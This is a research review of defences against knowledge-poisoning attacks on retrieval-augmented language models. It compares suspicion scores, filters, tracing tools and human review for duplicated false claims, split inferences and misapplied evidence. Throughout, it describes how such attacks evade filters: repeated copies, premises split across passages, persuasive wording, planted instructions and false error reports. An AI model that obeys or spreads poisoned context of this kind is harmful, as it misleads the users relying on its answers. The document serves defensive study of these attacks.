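The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit, handles this case better. It is the average change in the result when a passage is added to the context, taken over every order in which the passages could be added. Suppose the result is 1 if the model gives the attacker's answer and 0 otherwise.

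| Attack | When the attacker's answer appears | Leave-one-out effect of each passage | Shapley value of each passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of a false claim | At least one is present | 0 | ½ |
| Split inference with two passages | Both are present | 1 | ½ |

*Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which uses Shapley values to choose passages, gives an example of leave-one-out failing on repeated material. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that leave-one-out also failed to divide credit properly among cooperating AI agents when one agent had a clone. Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation because they require an answer for every subset of the passages, which means 32 answers for five passages and 1,024 for ten. Sampling can reduce this number.

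Kumar and colleagues propose a less computationally demanding remedy: remove the top-scoring passage and run the test again on the rest. With five passages and two removals, this takes up to ten runs of the model. Once one copy is removed, the other should score highly. But both copies have low scores in the first round, so the remedy may remove a legitimate passage first. Kumar and colleagues have written the code for this test but have not reported results.

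Other filters look for the copies directly. *GuardRAG* (2026) groups retrieved passages by meaning and removes suspicious groups, without extra runs of the language model. Its weaknesses are the reverse of ZKIP's. It may fail when the search returns only a few poisoned passages, and it may remove honest passages that closely agree. Agreement among independent sources is normally a reason to believe a claim, so a reviewer would need to know whether the sources are independent.

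### Stable errors and influential honest passages

A planted passage can also go undetected when the wrong answer resembles the right one. The embedding model may place "1998" and "1999" close together, so the stability score is high even though the answer has changed from right to wrong. If the answering model is equally confident in both, the entropy term won't detect the change either. Comparing dates and numbers exactly would probably fix much of this problem for short answers, though harmless changes of wording would still need a looser comparison.

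Honest passages can also receive high suspicion scores. When only one retrieved passage contains the answer, removing it changes the answer, so the filter may discard the best evidence available. Kumar and colleagues attribute the loss of correct passages in their tests to this problem. Hu and colleagues found that true evidence can be as influential as misleading evidence, which suggests that measuring influence more accurately would not solve it.

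The scores are least reliable when the model has no good answer, because it may guess something different each time and make every passage look influential. Opinion questions and tasks with long written answers have a similar problem, since wording and emphasis vary even when none of the passages are malicious. In a queue sorted by raw score, such questions would push attacks further down.

### Split inference and misapplied evidence under leave-one-out

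Kumar and colleagues did not test ZKIP on split inference or misapplied evidence, but the method itself gives some idea of what to expect.

Leave-one-out should work well against split inference. The false conclusion needs both passages, so removing either one breaks it. Both should therefore score highly, and discarding one is enough to stop the attack. This works only if the attacker has planted each part once. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, who devised the split-inference attack InceptionRAG, found that its success on web-search questions rose from 84% to 97% when they increased the copies of one part from one to five. If both parts had spare copies, removing a single passage would not break the conclusion.

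A legitimate answer that depends on two passages would produce the same pattern. If one passage names a film's director and another gives the director's birthplace, removing either makes it harder to say where the director was born. The filter cannot distinguish this case from an attack using influence alone.

Misapplied evidence is a harder case. For the earlier question about how many academic staff joined the University of Hong Kong in 2024, the correct passage gives 123, and the misapplied one gives the 2023 figure, 108. If the system retrieves both, the scores depend on which passage the model used.

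| Answer with both passages | Effect of removing the 2023 passage | Effect of removing the 2024 passage | Likely top scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 108 (wrong) | Answer changes to 123 | None | The 2023 passage |
| 123 (right) | None | Answer may change to 108 | The 2024 passage |

In the first row, the filter removes the misleading passage and corrects the answer. In the second, which is probably more common, it removes the correct passage and may turn a right answer into a wrong one. In Wang and colleagues' tests, misapplied evidence rarely misled models that also had the correct passage, but it did so far more often when it was the only passage. A filter that removed the correct passage would therefore make the model more likely to be misled.

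Leave-one-out scores are therefore more useful for choosing which passages a person should review than for deleting passages automatically, because a person can see that the 2024 passage fits the question.

### Scores based on attention and similarity

Some filters estimate each passage's influence on the answer without generating extra answers. *Through the Stealth Lens* (Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues, 2026) does this with attention weights, which govern how much a language model draws on each earlier token when producing the next. Its AV Filter adds up the attention that the answer gives to the most attended tokens in each passage. If the totals vary too much, the filter removes the passage with the highest total and repeats the check. It improved accuracy by up to about 20% over other defences.

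The method is based on the idea that a few passages can override the rest only by having an unusually large influence, which leaves a trace. It assumes that most retrieved passages are benign and that at least two support the correct answer. When Choudhary and colleagues designed attacks to hide the trace, up to 35% succeeded.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested InceptionRAG against the AV Filter and four other filters. They planted two of the ten passages that the model received. The table compares InceptionRAG with PoisonedRAG on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one passage.

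| Filter | What it removes | PoisonedRAG success | Split-inference success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 76.2% | 90.3% |
| AV Filter | Passages with unusually high attention | 49.0% | 75.3% |
| FilterRAG | Passages with too many words related to the question | 11.6% | 15.3% |
| MIS | Passages that conflict with the largest consistent set | 65.0% | 78.6% |
| RAGForensics | Passages a language model judges harmful, one at a time | 13.4% | 51.0% |
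| RAGDefender | Groups of unusually similar passages | 13.0% | 24.4% |

The result for RAGForensics is the most relevant to human review. A language model reading passages one at a time stopped most of the PoisonedRAG attacks but fewer than half of the split-inference attacks, and a person reading the same way might have the same difficulty. FilterRAG did best here, but it responds to vocabulary rather than faulty inference. On web-search questions, 57% of the split-inference attacks still succeeded against it.

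These figures are for a version of the attack that adds wording to make the passages more persuasive and makes several attempts at each question. Without the extra wording, and with no filter, the attack succeeded on 66% of the HotpotQA questions. The rates in the table therefore show how well the filters work against a determined attacker, and do not isolate the effect of splitting the inference.

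Similarity between passages is also an unreliable sign of an attack. RAGDefender flags passages that are unusually alike, whereas GLAD flags outliers. *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (Qazi, McCrae and Nasir, 2026) tested both on fluent false evidence in which each planted sentence attacked a claim from a different angle. RAGDefender's detection rate was 27–38%, down from a previously reported 94%, while GLAD's was 70–86%.

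GLAD's rate is less impressive than it sounds, because the filter always discards ten of the 20 retrieved sentences, and removing ten at random would catch half of the planted ones on average. If six of the 20 were planted and GLAD caught 80% of them, about half of the discarded sentences would still be legitimate. Its scores might still help order a review queue, since a reviewer could start with the most suspicious sentence and would not have to discard a fixed number.

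### Answering from each document separately

The InceptionRAG paper also proposes a defence called HODOR. The model answers the question once from each document, without seeing the others, and the system returns the most common answer. An attack that splits an inference across two documents should fail because neither document leads to the false conclusion alone.

HODOR reduced attack success on every dataset and model that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues report. But it markedly lowered accuracy on HotpotQA when there was no attack, because it also blocks legitimate inferences across documents. That loss might be acceptable in a system for simple factual questions, but a research agent has to combine sources.

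Isolation also does little against the other attacks. If most of the documents repeat a false claim, that claim wins the vote. When a passage misapplies evidence, isolation prevents the model from comparing it with a correct passage, and in Wang and colleagues' tests that comparison protected the models almost completely.

A system could use the separate answers to flag cases for review without returning the majority answer. If the answer from all the documents together matches none of the separate answers, the model must have combined documents, misread something or relied on its own knowledge. This check would flag split inferences, but also legitimate answers that need several documents. Nobody appears to have tested it as a suspicion score. It would take *k* + 1 runs of the model, the same as ZKIP, and unlike leave-one-out, it should still work when an attacker has planted several copies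 of each part.

### Checking claims against outside evidence

ZKIP compares the model's answers only with one another. Automated fact-checking searches for new evidence about a claim and assesses whether that evidence supports it.

Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, proposed this as a defence for AI agents and tested how much the results of such checks would help. The test used 60 invented scenarios in areas such as finance, health and charity fraud. In each, 19 models decided whether to include a misleading document in a summary for a user. They included it about 88% of the time on average. Adding a sentence that refuted the document lowered this rate to 39%, adding a warning about its source lowered it to 15%, and adding both lowered it to 5%.

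A working system should gain less than this, because it would have to find evidence itself, whereas these models received a refutation and warning prepared for each document. Schlichtkrull reports that the best automated fact-checkers correctly judge only 60–65% of real-world claims. The evidence they find may also be poisoned. In Qazi and colleagues' experiments, false sentences made up at most 7.4% of the evidence collection but up to 35.2% of the sentences retrieved. A checker trained on that material lost up to 46.9% of its F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

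Fact-checking can catch attacks that contain a false statement, but only if the system checks that statement. To save money, Schlichtkrull's proposed system would first choose the claims most worth checking, so it could easily skip the false premise in a split inference. Checking every premise the answer depends on would be safer but slower. Neither approach would catch misapplied evidence, because the evidence itself is true.

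The strong effect of source warnings is encouraging for review because a warning applies to the whole document, so it can work even when the checker has not found the false sentence. A warning could also lead a model to reject true statements from a disreputable source, but the test could not measure that error because it included no honest documents.

### Checking that evidence fits the question

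Catching misapplied evidence requires comparing the passage with the question. Zhang, Huang and colleagues tried a simple version of this in *Lazy Grounding*, their study of such evidence. They instructed a search agent to keep the question's exact conditions in mind and to state what each piece of evidence supported before using it.

In a test on 100 xbench questions, each run three times, the GPT-5 mini agent adopted the neighbouring question's answer in 14.3% of runs with the instruction, down from 20.7% with the ordinary instructions. The 95% interval for the reduction is 0.7 to 12.0 percentage points, so the instruction could prevent very few of these errors or more than half of them.

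Accuracy without the misleading records stayed almost the same, at 64.3% compared with 64.0%. With the records, it rose only from 52.0% to 53.7%, much less than the 6.4-point fall in adoption. Some of the runs that avoided the neighbouring answer apparently ended in a different wrong answer. A score based only on how often the attacker's answer appeared would have overstated the benefit.

The instruction changes how the agent answers but doesn't produce a suspicion score. A separate check could produce one by testing whether each influential passage concerns the same person, place and date as the question. It would miss some cases, since the models in Wang and colleagues' study rejected fewer than two-thirds of out-of-scope passages when asked directly. It would also flag many legitimate pages about other years or places. Limiting the check to passages that changed the answer would reduce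 this problem, since an irrelevant page that the model did not use needs no review.

### Asking a model to find fallacies

A language model can also judge whether a passage's argument is sound. In two studies, the main problem was false alarms.

In *Socrates or Smartypants*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 502 Reddit posts containing fallacies and 502 ordinary, logically sound sentences. The models caught almost all the fallacies but also wrongly flagged many of the sound sentences. Models designed to reason step by step made this mistake more often than DeepSeek V3 and Grok-2, which answered directly. One of these reasoning models flagged the advice that beginners should start with a flat board as too general. Xu and colleagues suggest that asking a model about fallacies may bias it towards finding one.

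Filters have even more trouble with sound arguments that resemble fallacies. Citing an expert, for instance, is reasonable if the expert knows the subject and fallacious if not. *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (2026) tested a classifier on valid arguments of this kind. The classifier flagged 30 of the 53 arguments that human annotators had confirmed as valid (56.6%) as fallacious, compared with 16.6% of the benchmark's own non-fallacious examples. It seems to have learned to recognise types of argument more than errors in them.

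At a false-alarm rate of 56.6%, even a detector that caught every fallacy would be of little use on its own. If one argument in 100 were faulty, reviewers would read about 56 valid arguments for each faulty one. A fallacy detector would also do little to catch split inference, where the reasoning can be valid but a premise false, or misapplied evidence, which may contain no argument at all.

Language models can identify flaws in reasoning and still be persuaded by them. In *Truth or Sophistry?*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave models up to three fallacious arguments against their correct answers. Arguments that shifted the meaning of a word or misrepresented a position often changed the models' answers. Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from 2024, resisted only 29.4% of the attacks based on shifting meanings. A model that judges a passage could therefore be persuaded by the argument it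 is supposed to assess.

### Which scores could order a review queue

The best-supported score to start with is the change in the answer when a passage is removed. It directs reviewers to evidence that affected what the user saw, and it should flag false facts, split inferences and misapplied evidence when there are no duplicate passages. It will also flag honest passages that decided the answer, so reviewers should read a high-scoring passage before deciding whether to delete it. Until someone tests the entropy term separately, the stability term alone is probably the safer choice.

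The scores also need adjusting because ZKIP only has to rank the passages for a single question, whereas a review queue ranks cases across thousands of questions. Subtracting each question's median score from its highest score would lower the priority of questions on which the model was guessing. If five passages all score about 0.8, the difference is close to zero. In a two-passage split inference with scores of 0.85, 0.80, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, the difference is 0.80. This adjustment is untested, and it would fail if most of the retrieved passages were part of the attack.

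Reviewers should first look at influential passages that fail a scope check or conflict with outside evidence. These checks help separate misleading passages from good ones, which influence alone cannot do. Running them only on influential passages would also reduce the work required and the number of false alarms.

Coordinated copies need a separate list, ordered by similarity. Their leave-one-out scores are close to zero, so averaging the two measures could leave them in the middle of the queue, where nobody would reach them. Answers that appear only when the model combines documents also need their own list, if generating the separate answers is practical. The text classifier missed most of the poisoned passages on Natural Questions, and the fallacy detectors flag too many sound arguments, so both are poor choices for ordering any of these lists.

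No published study appears to have compared these scores as ways of ordering human review. Such a comparison would need to count, for example, how many attacks reviewers found in the first 100 cases at a realistic base rate. Kumar and colleagues' zero success rate measures what happened after the filter removed a passage, so it does not show where the poisoned passage ranked.

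## What a person would check, and at which point

Whether reviewers can see what is wrong depends on when they review. A person could read a document before it enters the collection, read a draft answer with its question and passages before the user receives it, or investigate a bad answer after someone reports it.

The table shows whether a reviewer at each point has the material needed to find the fault, not whether they would find it.

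| Attack | Document before admission | Draft answer before release | Reported answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain false fact | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Faulty chain of reasoning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Split inference | Only one part at a time | Yes | Yes, after finding every part |
| Misapplied evidence | No | Yes | Yes |
| True facts selected or framed to mislead | Only with outside facts | Only with outside facts | Only with outside facts |

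### Before a document enters the collection

An admission reviewer reads one document at a time, before anyone has asked a question about it. This is enough to check a stated fact or follow an argument. It is also a good time to check who posted the document and what else they posted, because the reviewer can block a whole batch before it affects any answers.

The parts of a split inference may arrive weeks apart and look unrelated. In the earlier example about a shop's opening hours, a reviewer could find out that Monday is not a public holiday, but would have little reason to check such a minor statement. Misapplied evidence contains no false statement to find. The page giving the 2023 staffing figure is accurate, and a reviewer who rejected it because someone might ask about 2024 would have to reject almost every dated fact.

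Admission review is also a huge task for a large collection. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) gives the sizes of the collections behind Natural Questions and HotpotQA. The reading times below are based on illustrative figures of two minutes per passage and 1,600 working hours a year.

| | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Passages | 2,681,468 | 5,233,329 |
| Reading time | 89,000 hours | 174,000 hours |
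| Full-time reviewers needed to finish in a year | 56 | 109 |
| Possible pairs of passages | 3.6 trillion | 13.7 trillion |

The last row matters for split inference, since reviewers would have to compare passages with one another to find it by reading.

Reviewers doing this reading would rarely find an attack. Tests of PoisonedRAG typically use five poisoned passages for each targeted question. If an attacker did the same for one question in the Natural Questions collection, about one passage in 536,000 would be poisoned, and a single reviewer would take 11 years, on average, to find each one.

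Reviewing only new documents is more realistic. At two minutes each, 1,000 new passages a day would take 33 hours of work daily, or about five full-time reviewers. A company could do this for its own manuals, but nobody could do it for the open web.

*CleanBase* (2026) describes a method for comparing documents on a scale that people can't. It links similar documents across a whole collection and searches the resulting graph for malicious ones. Some clean documents were also densely linked, which caused many false alarms in one version of the graph. Reviewers could check the clusters of linked documents and skip most of the collection. However, the parts of a split inference need not resemble each other, so this method could miss them.

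### Before the answer reaches the user

A reviewer can follow the whole inference once they have the question, the retrieved passages and the draft answer. This is the earliest point at which anyone can catch misapplied evidence. The reviewer can do so without knowing the right answer, for example by comparing "2023" in the passage with "2024" in the question.

Human review delays the answer. In Zhang, Xin and colleagues' tests, the system answered in about 1.3 seconds, whereas a person reading five passages at two minutes each would take ten minutes. Most chatbot users would not wait that long, though someone who has commissioned a long research report might.

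Reviewers could save time by starting with the passages that influenced the answer. Leave-one-out scores identify these passages when there are no duplicates, and Shapley values work even with duplicates. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) makes Shapley values more practical by testing only a sample of the possible combinations of passages. It tests at most ten combinations per passage, so ten passages require at most 100 combinations instead of 1,024. The model writes the answer once, and the method measures how likely that answer is with each combination. If the answer is likely only when two particular passages are both present, the reviewer should read them together.

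Research agents are harder to review because the passages they find early affect what they search for next. *When Failures Propagate* (2026) points out that inspecting a suspicious step does not establish that the step caused the final answer. To find out, someone has to change that step and rerun the rest. A reviewer therefore needs the agent's full list of searches as well as the pages it cites.

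Weak evidence suggests that the last searches deserve the most attention. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues varied when one agent saw a record that answered a neighbouring question. The agent adopted the wrong answer in 9% of runs when the record appeared early, 10% in the middle and 15% late. With only 100 runs for each position, the difference could be due to chance.

Selective evidence can still get past a reviewer at this stage. If every retrieved passage omits the same fact, the reviewer can't detect the omission from the screen and has to search for other sources.

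### After someone reports a bad answer

When someone reports an answer, the reviewer knows which answer is in doubt, and nobody is waiting for the result. But this review can only begin once somebody has noticed the error, and people usually ask questions because they don't know the answers. A user told that 108 academic staff joined a university, when the true number was 123, has no reason to report it. Reports will therefore tend to concern obvious errors, while reasoning attacks produce answers that look well supported. Misleading answers on disputed questions may never lead to a clear report.

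Once a report arrives, the reviewer has to find the passages responsible among millions. Three recent tools narrow this search, although one runs before the system answers and needs no report.

RAGForensics served as a filter in the tests of split inference described earlier, but Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, designed it for tracing. It works as follows:

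1. A user reports a question and the wrong answer.
2. The retriever fetches the top *k* passages for that question.
3. A language model reads each passage separately and judges whether it tries to induce the reported answer, regardless of whether that answer is correct.
4. The tool removes the passages that the model flags, retrieves again and repeats the check until it has *k* passages that the model considers clean.

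Zhang, Xin and colleagues' tool, RAGOrigin, looks beyond the passages the system originally retrieved:

1. It ranks the collection by similarity to the question and divides the ranking into groups of *k* passages.
2. The model answers the question from each group in turn. The search stops when half of the groups tested no longer produce the wrong answer. If the first two groups produce it and the next two do not, for example, the search stops after four.
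3. Each passage in these groups receives three scores. One measures its similarity to the question, another how well a language model can predict the question from the passage, and the last how well the model can predict the wrong answer from the question and that passage alone. The tool puts the scores on a common scale and averages them.
4. A clustering algorithm divides the passages into two sets by average score, and the tool labels the higher-scoring set as poisoned.

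The tool misses far fewer planted texts when it also checks passages ranked below the retrieved ones. When it was limited to the retrieved passages, it missed 45–48% of PoisonedRAG's planted texts on Natural Questions, probably because all five retrieved passages were often poisoned and the clustering still had to put some of them in the clean set.

TRACE, which Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, introduced in June 2026, runs between retrieval and answering:

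1. For each retrieved document, it calculates which words most increase the model's tendency to begin an answer.
2. It keeps words or phrases that are influential in several documents, as these may be the answer an attacker wants.
3. It repeats the calculation for each candidate, looking for the words that most push the model towards it. If the same words recur across enough documents, the tool raises an alert.

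These calculations use the model's gradients, which show how its output would respond to small changes in the input. TRACE therefore works only for operators with access to the model's internals.

| Tool | What it returns | Attacks missed | False alarms | Reasoning attacks in its own tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGForensics | Passages that promote the reported answer | Up to 3.2% of poisoned passages | Up to 2.7% of clean passages | None |
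| RAGOrigin | The higher-scoring set of passages | Under 1% of poisoned passages | Up to 3% of clean passages | One two-passage attack |
| TRACE, balanced setting | An alert and a suspected target answer | 12% of attacked questions | 13% of clean questions | None |

The low error rates for RAGForensics come from tests on PoisonedRAG and planted instructions. Zhang, Xin and colleagues found that it missed 54–87% of the poisoned texts from four other attacks, which aim to make a system refuse to answer. They blame instructions in those texts that misled the judging model. As on HotpotQA, the filter was weak against split inference on the other two datasets that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues used, where the attack still succeeded on 48% and 54% of questions.

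RAGOrigin did much better on its two-passage attack, missing at most 2% of the poisoned passages and wrongly flagging at most 4% of the clean ones. But this test was easy because each planted passage included the target question, which should raise both of the scores that measure a passage's relation to the question. In the published example, one of the passages is an instruction to the model, so the attack relies only partly on inference. Without such clues, the tool might miss an inference split across passages, because the score for predicting the wrong answer is computed for each passage alone.

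TRACE looks for the same answer in several documents, so it should catch coordinated copies, the main weakness of leave-one-out tests. Because it depends on this repetition, Chen and colleagues exclude isolated poisoned documents from its tested scope, and it would probably also miss a split inference made of two different passages. TRACE can also flag clean passages that agree. On 17 sets of results in which at least three clean passages supported the correct answer, it raised false alarms in 39% of tests. If one question in 100 were under attack, the balanced setting would produce about 15 false alerts for each real one. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend using the alerts to select cases for further checking.

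None of the three teams ran tests on misapplied evidence. If a page about 2023 were used to answer a question about 2024, RAGOrigin would probably flag the page, because it closely resembles the question and makes the wrong answer easy to predict. In that case, the tool would have found the right page but mislabeled it.

Tracing greatly reduces how much a reviewer has to read. In RAGOrigin's tests on PoisonedRAG, the published accuracy figures imply that roughly 43% of the passages in the narrowed search were poisoned on Natural Questions and 23% on HotpotQA. With five planted passages per question, a reviewer would have about 12 passages to read per question on Natural Questions and 22 on HotpotQA.

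In long documents, a reviewer can narrow the search further with RAGCharacter, a method from *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) that hides parts of the retrieved text and reruns the question to find the exact words responsible. The reviewer could start with those words but would still need the surrounding text to judge an argument.

### Reports that do not involve an attack

A wrong answer may come from the model's own training. RAGOrigin checks for this by asking the model the same question without any passages. If the model gives the same wrong answer, RAGOrigin attributes the error to the model. This check correctly identified 97% of the wrong answers collected from systems with no poisoning. RAGForensics removes the suspect passages and asks again, and if the answer stays the same, it rules out an attack as the cause.

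Neither check distinguishes an attack from a benign page that the model misused, because in both cases the model may answer correctly without the page and wrongly with it.

A reviewer would check whether the reported answer is wrong before checking the passages, because a report can also be an attack. Someone could report a correct answer as wrong so that the operator deletes the legitimate documents supporting it. RAGForensics would be easy to exploit this way because it does not check whether the answer is correct. RAGOrigin's clustering always labels one set of passages as poisoned, even when every passage is legitimate. Zhang, Xin and colleagues acknowledge this danger and recommend human verification.

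### The label a reviewer should give

A reviewer should judge the question, the passages that influenced the answer, and the conclusion drawn from them as one case. Five labels cover the possible findings.

| Label | When to use it | What the label applies to | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim | A statement in a passage is false | That statement, whatever the question | Correct or remove it |
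| Invalid step | The conclusion does not follow from the evidence | The step from evidence to conclusion | Reject the conclusion but keep any true evidence |
| Evidence for another question | A passage concerns a different person, time, place or quantity | The passage paired with this question | Set it aside for this question only |
| Misleading selection | Missing facts or a fairer arrangement would change the answer | The set of passages for this question | Add the missing facts and answer again |
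| Sound | True and relevant evidence supports the answer | The whole case | Accept the answer |

It makes sense for the reviewer to check first whether each passage fits the question and then whether the conclusion follows, because neither check requires outside research. If the answer is known to be wrong but passes both checks, at least one premise must be false. The reviewer can then find a split inference by looking for the false premise. Only that premise should get the label "false claim", with a note linking it to the other passages in the inference.

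When a reviewer marks a step invalid, they should also record whether it came from a passage or the model added it. For instance, the model read a count of 13 people as 13 hostages, though the posts had not mentioned hostages. Cases that the reviewer cannot resolve should stay out of the training data. Suspicions about who planted a passage belong in a separate field because they depend on different evidence.

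The audit in *Lazy Grounding* shows how separate questions can help. Three auditors judged each answer separately for the original question and the neighbouring one. They disagreed in three of the 40 cases, and only about the neighbouring question. A single verdict on each case would have hidden their agreement that the evidence did not support an answer to the original question.

Labelling pages "poisoned" or "clean" would give a detector contradictory training data. Suppose the system retrieves a 2023 staffing page for ten different questions and misuses it once. A classifier that reads only the page receives the same text ten times, labelled "poisoned" once and "clean" nine times. It can learn at most that the page has a 10% chance of being poisoned, which doesn't help find the bad answer. Adding the question to the input lets the classifier distinguish the cases, but it still has to learn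 from the same label that some pages are false and others merely irrelevant.

The five labels also differ in the information a detector needs. It needs outside evidence to recognise a false claim, but only the question and passage to recognise a mismatch between them. For an invalid step, it needs the conclusion and all the passages the conclusion draws on. For a misleading selection, it needs facts that the passages leave out, so training it on the retrieved text alone would probably fail.

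### The labels applied to one case

At the 2017 Academy Awards, the presenters announced *La La Land* as Best Picture, but *Moonlight* had won. Suppose someone asks which film officially won, and the system finds a page correctly stating that the presenters first announced *La La Land* and answers "*La La Land*".

An admission reviewer would rightly accept this page because it answers which film the presenters first announced. A reviewer who saw the draft answer would notice that the question is about the film that "officially won", while the page is about the one "first announced". The right label is "evidence for another question", and the system should keep the page and search again.

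If a user received the answer and reported it, the tracing tools could flag an accurate page as poisoned. A model asked without any passages would probably answer correctly that *Moonlight* won, so RAGOrigin's check would not attribute the error to the model. The tool would then search for poisoned passages and probably select the page about the announcement. A person would have to intervene to keep that page in the collection.

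Different evidence could lead to the same wrong answer and need a different label.

| Evidence | Label |
|---|---|
| "*La La Land* won Best Picture." | False claim |
| "The presenters announced *La La Land*, so it must have won." | Invalid step, plus a false claim in the conclusion |
| One page says the presenters first announced *La La Land*. Another says the Academy let the first announcement stand. | False claim, for the second page only |
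| A page describes *La La Land*'s 14 nominations, its six awards and the Best Picture announcement, but omits the correction. | Misleading selection |

The last case is close to the original one, and reviewers could reasonably disagree about it. A workable rule is to choose "evidence for another question" when the reviewer can point to a condition in the question that the page does not meet, and "misleading selection" when the reviewer needs a fact from elsewhere to see the fault. A reviewer who had never heard of the mix-up would take the announcement as proof of the official result and would probably label this case "sound".

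## How well people recognise misleading reasoning

A reviewer who can see the question, the passages and the draft answer has the information needed to find most reasoning attacks, but may still overlook them. In the closest studies, people had the simpler task of picking out planted documents or naming the fallacy in a short argument, with no question to compare the text against.

### Planted documents that read well

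In *SilentRetrieval*, Qian (2026) tested whether people notice documents planted by the attack of that name, which puts a false answer into a fluent document on the right topic. Ten annotators with research experience in natural language processing rated 600 documents on five-point scales. The set had 150 benign documents and 150 from each of three attacks: SilentRetrieval, PoisonedRAG and an older attack that produces garbled text. A document counted as flagged if its combined suspiciousness rating was 4 or more. The last column gives the detection rate of a GPT-4 filter that Qian tested separately.

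| Documents | Fluency | Suspiciousness | Flagged by people | Detected by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 4.52 | 1.42 | 7.3% | Not given |
| SilentRetrieval | 4.03 | 1.94 | 14.7% | 14.2% |
| PoisonedRAG | 2.83 | 3.58 | 56.7% | 71.4% |
| Garbled text | 1.87 | 4.24 | 83.3% | 89.3% |

People flagged 22 of the SilentRetrieval documents and 11 of the benign ones, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* ≈ 0.064). At these rates, if one document in 100 were planted, they would flag about 49 benign documents for every planted one.

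The annotators seem to have reacted mainly to bad writing, since they were more suspicious of less fluent passages. They rated only whether a passage looked factual and did not have to check whether its claim was true. The study therefore measures first impressions of false facts, and reviewers who checked the claims might do better. But a fluent reasoning attack would lack the clumsy wording that made the other documents suspicious.

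Qian also asked three volunteers with experience of editing Wikipedia whether passages would survive a first check of new pages. They thought 78% of the SilentRetrieval passages would, compared with 34% of PoisonedRAG's and 12% of the garbled ones. The set contained no genuine passages, so the result does not show how many of those they would have rejected.

### Medical reports that are wrong but consistent

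In *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had two PhD candidates in medicine search a pool of 200 medical texts for poisoned ones. A language model had poisoned these texts by changing the severity of a finding, the diagnosis or the urgency of the follow-up, and keeping the rest of the report consistent with the change. For example, a report of viral pneumonia might become one of pulmonary oedema.

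This poison is a false fact, although it resembles the false premise in a split inference. The report's conclusion follows from its findings, but the findings do not match the patient's X-ray, so someone who checked only the reasoning would approve the report. Without the image, even a specialist can judge only whether the report is plausible.

The readers' average F1 was 0.49 when 20 of the 200 texts were poisoned and 0.09 when two were. Yang and colleagues conclude that experts struggle to find the poison, especially when there is little of it. However, F1 falls with rarity even if skill stays the same, as in the earlier example of the text classifier. For base rate *b*, catch rate *c* and false-alarm rate *f*:

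F1 = 2*bc* ÷ (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f* + *b*)

When *b* is small, false alarms on clean texts, (1 − *b*)*f*, make up most of the denominator. The table compares the measured scores with those of three hypothetical readers with constant skill.

| Poisoned texts in 200 | Base rate | Measured F1 | Catches 50%, false alarms 5% | Catches 60%, false alarms 10% | Flags every text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
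| 5 | 2.5% | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 5% | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 10% | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.18 |

A reader who always caught 60% of the poisoned texts and wrongly flagged 10% of the clean ones would get almost exactly the same scores as the two candidates. The rarity of poisoned texts could therefore explain the fall in scores by itself. Yang and colleagues report only F1, so other pairs of rates might also fit. The candidates did show some skill, since they scored well above a reader who flags everything.

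The score at 1% is also very uncertain. Someone who flagged 21 texts and was right about one would get an F1 of 0.087. If the 21 flags also included the other poisoned text, the F1 would double to 0.17.

### Whether people miss more when attacks are rare

People may also get worse at catching rare targets, which would add to the arithmetic effect. Psychologists have studied this mostly in visual search, such as searches for weapons in baggage scans or tumours in medical images.

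They describe a searcher's performance with two numbers. Sensitivity, *d*′, measures how well the person can tell targets from other items. The criterion measures how much evidence the person needs before reporting a target. If *z* converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve, then:

*d*′ = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

criterion = −½ [*z*(catch rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

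*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combines 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared searches in which 1–30% of trials had a target with searches in which about half did. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence to report one, by about 1.8 standard deviations, while sensitivity did not change significantly. In some of the experiments the paper reviews, misses rose from 10% to 30–40%. The true shift may be smaller, because the less precise studies reported larger effects, which can be a sign of publication bias. Caruso and colleagues were also able to analyse fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified.

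A change in the criterion can make F1 misleading. Suppose a reviewer who catches 60% of poisoned passages, with a false-alarm rate of 10%, raises the criterion by 0.5 and keeps the same *d*′. In 10,000 passages, of which 100 are poisoned, the results would be:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned passages caught | 60 | 40 |
| Clean passages flagged | 990 | 370 |
| F1 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

F1 improves although 20 more poisoned passages get through. Anyone testing human reviewers should therefore report the catch rate and the false-alarm rate separately.

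It is less clear that the effect extends to reading. *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues) found no statistically significant effect of how common the fabricated speeches were in five experiments with 2,215 people. Studies of phishing emails disagree on whether people miss more of them when they are rare. Reviewers will probably miss somewhat more reasoning attacks when the attacks are rare, but the size of the effect in visual search is a poor guide to how many more.

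The shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Reviewers of real answers would seldom get feedback so quickly, so the shift may be smaller for them. Boredom may also contribute. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people and attributed most misses of rare targets to lapses of attention. That would be a reason to keep review sessions short.

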